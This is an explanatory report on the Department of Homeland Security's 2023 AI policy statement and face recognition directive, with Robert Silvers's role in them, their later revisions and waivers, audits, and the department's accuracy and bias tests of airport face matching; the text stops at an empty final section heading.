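# The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 rules on artificial intelligence and face recognition, and Robert Silvers's part in them

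## What did DHS issue in 2023, and what was Robert Silvers's part in it?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the US federal department whose responsibilities include border control, airport security, immigration enforcement and disaster relief. It works through agencies and offices that it calls components. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staffs the border crossings, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) enforces immigration law inside the country. Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that DHS deals with more people each day than any other federal agency (*How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2023). By then the department had published a list of 41 ways it used AI.

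In 2023 DHS adopted two internal rules on AI and face recognition. Policy Statement 139-06, of August 8, set out principles for how components may acquire and use AI. Directive 026-11 covered face recognition and face capture, the automated taking of face images. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the directive to September 11 in *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025). Robert Silvers had duties under both rules as Under Secretary for Strategy, Policy, and Plans, the head of the DHS policy office. He was sworn in on August 10, 2021, according to NYU (2021), where he also taught. He still held the post in August 2024 and has since left it.

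The two documents differ in rank. Under DHS's *Directives System* (2008), which governs the department's internal rules, a policy statement comes from the Secretary's office and addresses the broad aims of a major program. A directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities for continuing business. If it applies to more than one component, the Under Secretary for Management issues it after a department-wide review. An instruction explains how to carry out a directive and may not add policy or duties. A policy statement may lead to a directive, but need not. In 2023, DHS issued a policy statement of principles for AI in general. For face recognition, it issued a directive without first issuing a policy statement on it. Both documents bind DHS staff, but neither is a regulation, so a later Secretary can change them more easily.

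### How face recognition works

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes three steps that most systems follow. The software first detects whether an image contains a face. It then extracts the face's distinctive features and turns them into a mathematical description called a template. Finally, it compares that template with one or more stored templates and gives each pair a similarity score.

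In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity and the software compares the face with a single photo. When a traveler presents a mobile driver's license to TSA, for example, the reader takes a picture and checks it against the one on the license. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the software searches a collection of photos to find who the person may be. TSA's Touchless PreCheck does this by comparing a passenger's face with a gallery of photos that passengers had already given the government. Investigators can run the same kind of search on a picture of an unknown suspect. The search usually returns a list of candidates in order of likelihood, as ICE (2021) explained in a memo to its investigators. A person must then review the list, and under the memo no candidate on it counts as a positive identification.

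No similarity score proves that two pictures show the same person, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system declares a match. For a given algorithm and image quality, raising the threshold reduces false positives (matches between different people) but increases false negatives (missed matches). Which error matters more depends on the setting. A false negative at an airport checkpoint sends a traveler to an officer who checks the ID by eye, whereas a false positive in an investigation can send officers after the wrong person.

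Searching also makes a false positive more likely, because every photo in the database is another chance for error. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, an impostor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing a single verification. A search through a million photos at the same threshold will produce about ten wrong matches on average. A system that always returns its best candidates will return them even when the person is not in the database.

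The errors also affect some groups more than others. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 DHS-sponsored study of 158 face recognition systems, 99 percent of which gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned participants. If the same threshold applies to everyone, people whose scores tend to be lower will more often fail to match their own photos.

### From the defense law to the September announcement

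The policy statement began with an order from Congress. The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) is part of the annual defense law, the *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), which the president approved on December 23, 2022. In section 7224(b), Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to issue policies and procedures on acquiring and using AI. These had to give full consideration to privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, and security against misuse.

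The 180-day deadline was June 21, 2023. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas signed the policy statement on August 8, 48 days late, and DHS announced it on September 14. Section 7224(b) sets no penalty for delay.

It is arguable whether the statement satisfied the law even then. Congress had asked for procedures as well as policies, and under DHS's own system detailed procedures belong in instructions. The policy statement left these for later. A formal directive and instruction on AI were due within 12 months, according to the trade news site HSToday, and new procedures would follow from them. Hysen still presented the statement to Congress as the document the defense law required.

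In March 2023, Mayorkas asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council to advise him on an AI strategy for the department. The council formed one subcommittee on how DHS could use AI and another on how it should defend against hostile uses. In a memo of April 20, Mayorkas created an AI Task Force led by Hysen and Dimitri Kusnezov, the Under Secretary for Science and Technology.

The task force had a one-year term and had to submit a plan within 45 days and a progress report every 60 days after that, according to FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security*. Its four priorities were trade and supply chains, fentanyl, online child sexual abuse, and the effect of AI on the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids. They did not include writing rules for DHS itself, although Mayorkas promised that the department would test its AI for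 bias. Yet in its September announcement, DHS credited the task force with developing both documents.

In a May 15 letter (House Oversight Committee, 2023), subcommittee chair Nancy Mace complained that the April memo never mentioned border security and worried that the task force would further fragment the federal approach to AI. This early pressure from Congress did not push for tighter safeguards. When Hysen testified before the same subcommittee four months later, he opened with drug seizures at the border.

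The directive had a different origin. Section 7224(b) does not mention face recognition, but GAO, Congress's audit agency, had been examining how federal law enforcement agencies used it. GAO found that four of seven agencies had no specific guidance on face recognition and civil rights, and one of those four was in DHS. DHS planned to finish a department-wide policy by December 2023 and announced the directive about three months early, on September 14. In his written testimony that day, Hysen still promised a face recognition policy "in the near future".

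That announcement presented the two documents together and named Hysen the department's first Chief AI Officer. It quoted Mayorkas and Hysen but did not mention Silvers.

### Who held which power

Mayorkas signed the policy statement, and Silvers's role under it was small. The statement provided for an AI Policy Working Group, which would recommend a lasting system of AI governance to the Secretary and advise DHS components on risks. HSToday reported that six officials were to establish the group: Hysen, Kusnezov, the chief procurement officer, the chief privacy officer, the officer for civil rights and civil liberties, and Silvers.

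Even this much was at Mayorkas's discretion. In section 7224(b) Congress named four officials who had to take part in making the AI policies, those for procurement, information technology, privacy and civil rights, and left any others to the Secretary's judgment. The policy office was not on the list. (Neither was Kusnezov's science office, which went on to co-lead the task force.)

Silvers had more to do under the directive. He was to lead department-wide strategy and policy on face recognition and ensure compliance. Randolph Alles, the acting Under Secretary for Management, had overall responsibility. Hysen, as chief information officer, oversaw the buying and running of face recognition systems and approved their uses in coordination with the head of the component concerned. Kusnezov was to develop accuracy measures and testing procedures.

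Silvers had a duty to ensure compliance, but he did not make the decisions that would enforce it. Hysen had the power to approve, and DHS named Hysen's office, the Privacy Office and the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties to review new uses. When a component wanted an emergency approval, its head applied to Hysen, and Silvers received notice along with the privacy and civil rights offices. Silvers could object, but Hysen made the decision.

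His office was also behind on related work. Biometric Update's *US feds say right words about updating biometrics policy* describes a September 2023 audit in which the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, criticized the office. The department's strategic framework for biometrics (identifying people by faces, fingerprints, irises and the like) had not changed since 2015 and no longer matched what components were doing. The inspector general told Silvers to update it, and wanted his office to write a department-wide policy on collecting and using every kind of biometric data. DHS agreed to both. The new directive could only partly meet the second demand because it covered only faces.

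### What Silvers argued in public

In October 2023, Silvers told a conference of the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology in Arlington, Virginia, that DHS should be "early and aggressive adopters of the technology" and should also lead in writing rules for its own programs (GovCIO Media, *DHS Wants to Be an AI Early Adopter*, 2023). His examples were detecting fentanyl, which is hard to find because it takes up so little space, and airport screening, which AI could make faster and more accurate. He told Federal News Network that the September policies would protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy as DHS adopted the technology (*DHS sees need to be 'aggressive adopters' of AI tools*). He also said that the government had to be humble about how well it understood AI.

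At the same event, Silvers said that anyone judging an application of AI should ask how risky it is in absolute terms, but also "how safe is that compared to what we do now?" (Nextgov, *DHS to release AI guidance for critical infrastructure*, 2023). This is a sensible question at a checkpoint, where officers already compare faces with documents and make mistakes. It is less helpful for a search through millions of photos. No officer could do that by eye, so current practice offers no error rate for comparison.

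Beyond that conference, Silvers said little in public about DHS's own use of AI and spoke more often about cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and competition with China. In an August 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), he praised machine learning models that look for anomalies in a vehicle's travel history, and credited them with a recent stop that turned up 75 kilos of narcotics. This looks like the case that Hysen had described to Congress in September 2023, in which a CBP model flagged a car at the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego in under 1.4 seconds. Hysen said that referrals from such models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. He did not say how many drivers officers had stopped and searched without finding anything, so the seizures do not show how accurate the models were.

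Silvers's fullest statement on face recognition came at an internet policy conference in February 2024, in answer to a question from the audience (transcript in State of the Net, *Fireside Chat with Under Secretary Robert Silvers*, 2024). Alex Howard asked whether DHS would consider a moratorium on the technology under any conditions, for instance if it turned out to be wrongly targeting people on a wide scale. Silvers did not say whether it would. He called face recognition "overwhelmingly popular with travelers" because it saves them time, and pointed to automatic deletion of data, short retention periods and audits. He acknowledged that it could be a tool for repression in the wrong hands, and said that the safeguards should be open to independent verification. But he did not mention the directive, by then five months old, or its requirement to test for bias. Deletion and retention limits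 protect a traveler's data after the scan, but they do not help a person whom the system has matched to someone else.

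## What did the AI policy statement require, and what replaced it?

Besides face recognition, DHS components in 2023 used AI to look for fraud in asylum claims and predict which immigrants would abscond. Policy Statement 139-06 covered all of the department's AI. In it, Mayorkas set out principles, required components to finish some paperwork within two weeks, and left the detailed rules for later.

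### The principles of August 2023

DHS's AI first had to conform to Executive Order 13960, which President Trump issued in December 2020 to promote trustworthy AI in government. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) explains that the order requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses, except classified and sensitive ones. An inventory does not restrict any tool, but outsiders cannot check whether DHS keeps its other promises without knowing which tools it has.

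The policy statement allowed the department's components to use AI only if the use was lawful and improved their work. The first condition added little because officials already had to obey the law. The second could have ruled out some tools, since a component would have to show that its software works better than the method it replaces. Silvers recommended this comparison with current practice.

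Mayorkas barred components from collecting or using data for AI, or setting up AI systems that make or support decisions, "based on the inappropriate consideration" of traits such as race, gender and ethnicity. He also called for testing and for disparate impact analysis, which compares results by group to see whether a rule or tool that treats everyone alike on its face leads to worse outcomes for one group. Suppose a fraud detector flags 6 percent of the applications from people with limited English and 2 percent of the rest. The gap does not prove that anyone meant to discriminate or that the detector is wrong, so the analyst has to find out whether the flagged applications really contain more fraud, and whether another tool would catch as much with a smaller gap.

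Under another principle, DHS would not use AI to "improperly profile, target or to discriminate against" anyone because of those traits, or in retaliation for exercising constitutional rights, as Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023) reported. It also promised not to use AI for "improper" systemic, indiscriminate or large-scale surveillance or tracking of people.

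Under the remaining principles, DHS would use a framework to manage the risks of its AI systems, secure the systems, keep people overseeing them, and offer redress to anyone they harmed. Redress depends on notice, because people cannot contest a score they don't know about.

Mayorkas gave each component two weeks to name a representative and submit a list of its current and planned AI uses, along with any existing AI policies. These tasks did not require a component to stop, change or test a tool. Lasting rules had to wait for the AI Policy Working Group and the formal directive, which was due by August 2024.

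### What "improper" leaves to officials

DHS said it would not collect or disseminate data used in AI activities based on "inappropriate consideration" of race and other traits. The Hill's *DHS unveils new guidelines on AI use* quoted those words further down but left out this one of Mayorkas's qualifiers in its opening line, which said that DHS "will not collect or disseminate data used in artificial intelligence (AI) activities". Taken literally, that would rule out using AI at all, because every AI system runs on data.

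Critics of DHS also left out part of the policy's wording. In September 2024 some 140 organizations wrote to Mayorkas, in *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication* (2024), that CBP's surveillance towers on the border contradicted DHS's pledge not to use AI for "surveillance, or tracking of individuals". The pledge covered only improper surveillance on a large scale. Whether the towers broke it depends on whether watching a border is improper, and the organizations did not argue that point. The digital rights group EFF, which signed the letter, included the word "improper" when it quoted the pledge in its own account.

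There are good reasons to qualify a ban on considering traits such as race, religion or nationality. An asylum officer has to consider an applicant's religion or nationality if that is why the applicant fears persecution, and an engineer who tests a system for racial bias needs data on race.

A footnote to Mayorkas's statement limited how freely officials could interpret such words. It said that AI must meet the law already governing each field, so an official could not excuse illegal profiling by calling it appropriate. But the footnote helps least where the law is permissive or silent. If a DHS component may lawfully buy location data on a million people, existing law does not settle whether tracking them with AI is "improper", and someone at DHS has to decide. Mayorkas also used the phrase "where appropriate", which gives officials still more room because it lets them decide whether a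 duty applies at all.

Hysen's description was much stronger than the text. DHS (2023) quoted him saying the new policies would "ensure that the Department's use of AI is free from discrimination". Principles with these qualifiers could not ensure that without testing and people with the power to act on the results.

### Whether DHS followed its own statement

The most detailed outside criticism came in June 2024 from two immigrant rights groups, Mijente and Just Futures Law. Their report, *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024), drew on years of research into DHS's tools, on the department's public inventory, and on records the groups had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. It focused on tools that affect decisions about individuals.

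Several belonged to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the component that decides applications for citizenship, visas and asylum. One, Predicted to Naturalize, recommended decisions on citizenship applications. Another, Asylum Text Analytics, searched asylum applicants' stories for repeated language that might be plagiarized. Mao and colleagues worried that it would wrongly flag people with limited English, since plagiarism detectors in schools have done so. They found no sign that USCIS had tested for this problem.

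An ICE tool called the Hurricane Score rated immigrants under electronic monitoring by how likely they were to abscond. The ICE contractor that ran the monitoring program updated the ratings every week.

Mao and colleagues concluded that there was "no evidence" that DHS was complying with its 2023 statement. They found no published impact assessments, no process for telling people that AI had counted against them, and no way to opt out. These findings are good evidence of how little DHS had disclosed, but weaker evidence that it had broken its rules, because the researchers could not see tests that a DHS component had run but not published. Most of the violations they listed were of a different rule, a March 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memo set far more specific duties than Mayorkas's principles.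 It gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to bring a tool into compliance or stop using it, so in June the deadline was still more than five months away.

The groups had stronger evidence for their claims about the inventory. ICE had used the Hurricane Score since February 2019, but DHS still had not listed it in the public inventory in June 2024. Some USCIS programs disappeared from the inventory in November 2023. When a researcher asked why, DHS put them back without explanation.

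GAO had found related problems in February 2024, when it checked whether DHS had followed 11 practices for managing AI in a cybersecurity tool that detects personal information. DHS had fully followed four of the practices, partly followed five, and not followed two. One of those two was recording where the data used to develop the tool came from.

In a reply to Just Futures Law that Fortune (2024) described that November, Hysen wrote that the Hurricane Score took account of factors including a person's violations, time in the program and travel documents. He said it did not decide on detention, deportation or surveillance but was "used to inform human decision-making". That may be accurate, but human review is not always a strong safeguard. Mao and colleagues cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output even when they are poor judges of its quality. An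 officer with a heavy caseload may also have little reason to overrule a score. Judging how much the score mattered would require data on how often officers departed from it and what happened when they did.

DHS disclosed far more in December 2024, when its new inventory listed 158 active uses of AI. DHS (2024) said it had increased the number of details recorded for each use from 17 to 54. The inventory still left out intelligence and national security systems. According to an early 2025 analysis in the online law journal Just Security, DHS had also classed some systems as having no impact on rights when they clearly affected individuals.

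The department's inspector general published an audit of its AI governance in January 2025. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), DHS had adopted an AI strategy in 2020 but had never written a plan to carry it out. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported that the Privacy Office had no formal way to identify which of its compliance reviews were due or to track them to completion. Several reviews, including some on generative AI tools, were unfinished in 2024. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted a method for assessing AI's risks but had not finalized it.

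The inspector general also found that DHS had documented 13 AI uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The department had limited evidence for its claim that its AI met federal requirements. DHS agreed with all 20 of the inspector general's recommendations, one of which was that the AI Policy Working Group develop a comprehensive risk management framework. Mayorkas had made a risk framework one of his principles 17 months earlier.

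The inspector general found that the offices responsible for catching discrimination lacked the staff and procedures to do so, though the audit did not establish that any particular tool discriminated. Spencer Reynolds, a former DHS intelligence lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, had predicted these weaknesses in late 2023. In *Homeland Security needs far better oversight before it embraces AI*, published in The Hill, he called the new AI principles "not reassuring". He wrote that the privacy and civil rights offices had tiny staffs to oversee a workforce of more than 260,000 and could not demand documents from the components they were supposed to check.

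### The directive of January 2025

DHS issued Directive 139-08 on January 15, 2025, five months after the deadline and five days before President Biden left office. Alles signed it as Under Secretary for Management, and it replaced the policy statement. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists what it prohibited:

- relying on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement action, civil enforcement action or the denial of government benefits;
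- using AI to make or support decisions based on "unlawful or improper consideration" of protected traits, emotional state or predictions of future behavior;
- improperly profiling, targeting or discriminating against people on the same grounds;
- unlawful or improper surveillance that is systemic, indiscriminate or large-scale;
- sharing data or AI output with outsiders for uses that break the law or government policy;
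- any other use that breaks the law or government policy.

The first ban improved on the 2023 principles because it omits the word "improper" and an investigator can check whether an arrest had any basis besides an AI output. The directive also went further on purchasing. *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition* (Edwards, 2025) reports that technical requirements in AI contracts had to cover testing, risk management and data ownership. The directive also applied to DHS's intelligence offices and national security systems, according to *6 AI Uses Prohibited for Homeland Security Employees* (CDO Magazine, 2025), although the public inventory leaves these out.

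The other bans did not resolve the old difficulty. The phrase "unlawful or improper" suggests that some lawful uses are also improper, but officials still had to decide which ones. The ban on relying on AI alone does not cover a tool like the Hurricane Score, as Hysen described it, because an officer always considers other information too.

A similar distinction now decides which tools get extra safeguards. OMB replaced its memo in April 2025, under President Trump. The new version has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Another 46 were of a type that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but DHS had decided they were not, usually because the AI only supported a decision.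 One of them was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records. DHS said ELITE produced only address data. That is true of a single output, but officers need an address to find the person they want to arrest.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to OMB's standard or stop using them. DHS did not publish its updated inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that in the new inventory CBP had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier account of the tool's safeguards. ICE had moved a license plate reader back to pilot status and removed the safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from most of the requirements if they are small and short,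 but this tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also retired the Hurricane Score, more than seven years after introducing it.

The update was better in places. TSA reclassified one screening tool as high-impact, and ICE fully described the risks of its translation software, though the software had been running for a year by then. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

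### The 2026 revision and the power to waive

A revised Directive 139-08 took effect in September 2026, and DHS released it in early October without an announcement. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found the revision mostly in line with the 2025 version. DHS kept the ban on improper large-scale surveillance almost unchanged but removed or edited passages on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability.

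It also narrowed the job of the chief privacy officer, who previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now must ensure that it "complies" with them. The change makes it harder for the officer to object to a tool that breaks no rule but leaves people with less privacy in practice.

Another addition requires DHS to share its AI models and code across the government and to publish code as open source. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told Wilkinson that this could make DHS more transparent. But he worried that one component would adopt a model that DHS had reviewed for another component's quite different mission.

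The most disputed change allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman said. He pointed out that the privacy and civil rights offices do not review waivers, that the department does not have to tell Congress or the public about them, and that they never expire. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center noted that a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but she still called it "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through" because she thinks any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explained the conflicts away.

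Under OMB's 2024 memo, a chief AI officer could already waive safeguards that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. In May 2024, Brennan Center writers warned about these waivers in Just Security's *As DHS Implements New AI Technologies, It Must Overcome Old Shortcomings*. They wanted DHS to refuse waivers for new technology and set a time limit on the rest. DHS has instead extended the waiver power to its own list of prohibited uses.

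The legal condition on waivers prevents the chief AI officer from authorizing what a statute forbids, though the statute would forbid it even without the directive. The officer can waive restrictions that DHS has added to the law, such as the ban on surveillance that is lawful but improper. Even before the revision, an official could get around that ban by deciding that a program was proper. A waiver at least requires someone to make an explicit exception, though the public may never learn of it.

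In September 2026, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would allow the agency to monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud in advance. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's use of AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements. If the contractor uses AI, ICE's own information office will assess whether that use is consistent with the revised directive, but this assessment would come after the contract was awarded. The spokesperson did not say whether DHS would rule out a waiver.

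## What did the face recognition directive require, and was it carried out?

DHS investigators had used face recognition for years before the department adopted Directive 026-11. In September 2023, GAO reported on seven federal law enforcement agencies, three of them in DHS, that used face recognition services run by companies and nonprofits. All seven at first let staff use these services without requiring training in face recognition, and the agencies that kept records ran about 60,000 searches while they had no such requirement. The software returns people who resemble the person in the photo, so an untrained reviewer can easily mistake the closest lookalike for a match. GAO also found that some agencies lacked specific civil rights guidance. The directive gave all DHS components one set of rules.

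### The rules and their limits

*DHS Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition* (2023), a client note by the law firm Perkins Coie, quotes the directive's definitions. Face recognition covers both verification and identification. Face capture detects a face in a picture or video and extracts it. It includes liveness detection, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, rather than, for example, a printed photo. Face analysis estimates a person's characteristics from an image.

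The directive covered both capturing faces and recognizing them. At a boarding gate, for example, a camera captures a passenger's face by picking it out of the video, and software then compares that face with a passport photo to recognize it. Because both steps were covered, a component could not avoid the directive by collecting faces now and searching them later.

DHS was strictest about face analysis, which it banned except for specific uses related to estimating age, each of which needed approval from the department's oversight bodies. The ban covered software meant to identify emotions or ethnic origin from a face, even if it performed well in tests.

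Testing was the main safeguard for face recognition and face capture. DHS had to review the systems it already used and then test them periodically for bias, following international standards and guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. Shared standards make it harder for a vendor to choose a test that favors its product. The tests can measure the gap between groups, but officials still have to decide how large a gap to accept. Perkins Coie, a firm that advises suppliers, warned that companies selling AI to DHS might face new testing requirements.

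The directive gave US citizens a right to opt out of face recognition, but only in certain uses outside law enforcement. Noncitizens, including permanent residents, got no such right. TSA goes further than the directive and lets travelers in general refuse the airport scan, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). For noncitizens, this option depends on TSA policy, which the agency could change without violating the directive.

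When DHS used face recognition for identification, it could not use a match as the "sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions", as quoted by HSToday. Civil enforcement matters because most immigration arrests are civil. Under the rule, an agent who has only a match must look for another basis before acting.

How much protection this gives depends on the other evidence. Suppose an investigator runs a blurry picture of a thief through face recognition software and shows the resulting candidate's photo to a witness, who agrees that this is the man. The witness's agreement is not independent of the match, because the software picked the candidate for looking like the thief and the witness may be making the same mistake. A receipt or phone record that places him elsewhere would be a much better check. Human review of the match has a similar weakness if the reviewer only asks whether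 the two faces look alike.

The directive banned mass monitoring more firmly than Policy Statement 139-06, which prohibited only "improper" large-scale surveillance. Under the directive, DHS does not use these technologies "to enable systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking". Because this wording omits "improper", an official could not defend a mass tracking program by arguing that its purpose was proper. People could still disagree about when many individual scans add up to wide-scale monitoring.

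In the same sentence, DHS promised not to profile, target or discriminate against anyone "solely" for exercising constitutional rights. This protection is weaker because if agents scan a demonstrator and say they also suspected her of obstructing them, the protest is no longer their only stated reason.

The directive also limited the sharing of face data and required components to secure their systems against cyberattacks. Neither HSToday nor Perkins Coie lists a rule specific to children, although children's faces change quickly and an old photo may no longer match. DHS later said that it handled minors' data with heightened care, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. That general statement is hard to check because it does not specify what DHS may collect from children or how long it may keep the data.

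### How a component got approval

Normally, the privacy and civil rights offices reviewed a new use alongside the chief information officer's staff before the chief information officer approved it.

For emergencies there was a faster route:

1. The head of the component asks the chief information officer in writing for an expedited approval. The use must fall within the mission of DHS or the component, and the circumstances must be urgent.
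2. The Under Secretary for Strategy, Policy, and Plans (Silvers, in 2023), the chief privacy officer and the civil rights office receive notice.
3. The chief information officer may grant provisional approval for 30 days.
4. Within those 30 days, the component must begin the steps needed to comply with the directive and its accompanying instruction.

A component could therefore begin scanning faces before the privacy and civil rights offices had even started a review. The urgent use still had to comply with the directive, so the sole-basis rule and the ban on mass monitoring applied even in an emergency. But the passage that HSToday quoted required the component only to begin its compliance work within 30 days, and it set no limit on renewals. An official could follow the procedure and have an unfinished review when the approval expired.

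### What DHS's own tests found

The directive required a report on how DHS was using the technology, and the department published one on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. DHS had identified 14 uses and reported on eight, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*. Five of the eight were CBP's: boarding checks on departing flights, entry checks for air passengers, entry checks for pedestrians at land borders, and a portal and a phone app for the Global Entry trusted traveler program. TSA had two, its ordinary ID check and Touchless PreCheck. Homeland Security Investigations, part of ICE, had the eighth, which was searching for victims and perpetrators of child sexual abuse.

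DHS based the reviews on its own tests, operating statistics and tests by third parties. It examined the most significant uses at a laboratory in Maryland. The science office tested TSA's systems in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers. The ID check, which by then operated at more than 80 airports, captured and matched faces correctly more than 99 percent of the time and took an average of 23 seconds per person. The matching success rate was lowest for Black volunteers, at 98 percent.

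At a success rate of 98 percent, a million Black travelers would have about 20,000 failed matches, while a million travelers overall, at a rate above 99 percent, would have fewer than 10,000. DHS found that results did not vary significantly by race. Chance could explain a gap of this size, since if 400 of the volunteers were Black, a 2 percent failure rate would mean eight people. The test is good evidence that the system works for the great majority of every group, but weaker evidence that it works equally well for all groups.

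CBP's results had the same problem. The lowest success rate for any group was 97 percent, and the measured differences by skin tone, race and age were as large as 2 or 3 percentage points. DHS acknowledged that it had designed the tests to detect only differences of 5 points or more, so it could not tell whether these smaller ones were real. This is a weakness in the design, because the tests might miss a system that fails for 5 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, even though it fails five times as often for the first group.

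Touchless PreCheck, still a prototype, did worse. Its face matching worked well, but the step before it, in which software confirms that a photo contains a face, succeeded only 93 percent of the time, Nextgov reported. The rate varied by skin tone, race, gender and age, from 88 to 97 percent. TSA quickly added a manual photo step, which takes only 2 or 3 seconds, and planned to test new algorithms. The directive worked as intended in this case, since DHS tested the system, found a fault that affected some people more than others, and fixed it.

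Hysen, who had left the department by then, said that DHS had "the most stringent requirements of any federal agency" for using and testing face recognition. He also said that fully operational systems worked more than 99 percent of the time, a figure that excluded the prototype with the worst result.

The published success rates also leave out much of what matters in an investigation. They mostly reflect how often a system fails to capture a face or recognize a genuine traveler, not how often it would match a stranger. The rates Nextgov and Biometric Update reported all came from travel systems. For the child abuse investigations, which use tools such as the commercial face search engine Clearview AI, DHS described procedures instead. It said that investigators use face recognition only after exhausting other techniques, and that a person reviews each lead and finds further evidence before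 anyone acts on it.

### Why airport results do not carry over to the street

Face recognition is easier at an airport than on a street. The traveler stands still, looks into a fixed camera in decent light and wants the system to succeed. The comparison photo usually comes from a passport or license, and the ordinary TSA check uses only one. An agent on a street may be photographing someone who is moving, turning away or standing in shadow, and may not know whose photo to compare it with. Poor pictures lose some of the detail that distinguishes people, and lab tests on good pictures can't measure how many errors this will cause.

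The number of photos makes a larger difference. Suppose an airport gallery holds 3,000 people, and the system wrongly matches 0.3 percent of those who are not in it. If 1,000 people who are not in the gallery step up to the camera, the system will match about three of them to somebody else. Few people outside the gallery will reach the camera if passengers have to enroll before using the lane, and an officer can sort out the mistakes.

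Each of those 1,000 searches involves 3,000 comparisons, so a false positive rate of 0.3 percent per search means roughly one error per million comparisons. Mobile Fortify, the phone app that immigration agents use, draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). At one error per million comparisons, searching all of those images for one face would produce about 1,200 wrong matches.

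For such a search, a sensible operator would require a much higher similarity score than the airport does, use a more accurate algorithm or search only part of the database. But with a stricter threshold, the system would miss more matches, especially with bad photos. The 99 percent success rate applies to one system, with its own cameras, gallery and threshold, so a street search would need separate tests.

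### The privacy review that DHS did not do

In May 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog, released a staff report on TSA's face recognition. The Washington Times (2025) described it as "a relatively clean bill of health". The board considered the technology very effective and better than human screeners at matching faces with identity documents. Silvers had asked for this comparison with current practice. The board also thought the program carried less risk of abuse because it was voluntary.

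The directive required the department's chief privacy officer to conduct a privacy compliance review of TSA's program. Twenty months after DHS adopted the directive, the officer had not done so, according to *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group. TSA had also published no schedule for such reviews and had not promised to share the results with oversight bodies.

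Both readings are fair. DHS had tested how well the machines recognize people, with good results. A privacy compliance review covers whether a program meets its commitments on matters such as deletion, notice and access to data, which accuracy tests can't show. The lapse also occurred in one of the offices that were supposed to enforce the directive.

PCLOB's staff recommended regular independent audits, open to the public, and a comprehensive privacy impact assessment. They wanted TSA to make its vendors release information about their algorithms and training data. They also advised TSA to keep the program voluntary, and asked DHS to say whether the directive still applied, which had become unclear.

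Face scans are voluntary only for travelers who know they can refuse. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, collected accounts from hundreds of travelers over two years. Of these travelers, 99 percent received no verbal notice of their right to opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025).

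These figures do not describe the average passenger. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply to Fly?* explains that the group invited people to fill in scorecards, told them about the right to opt out and publicized the project on social media. People with a bad experience were probably more likely to respond. But travelers who already knew about the issue should also have been more likely to notice a sign. That makes the second figure more worrying, because TSA relies on signs to tell people that the scan is optional.

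The group urged TSA to stop deploying the technology. Its evidence better supports having officers tell passengers about the choice, which would take a few seconds per passenger. The group had also given written testimony to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which published *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) as its statutory enforcement report for that year.

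### Who could copy the passengers' images

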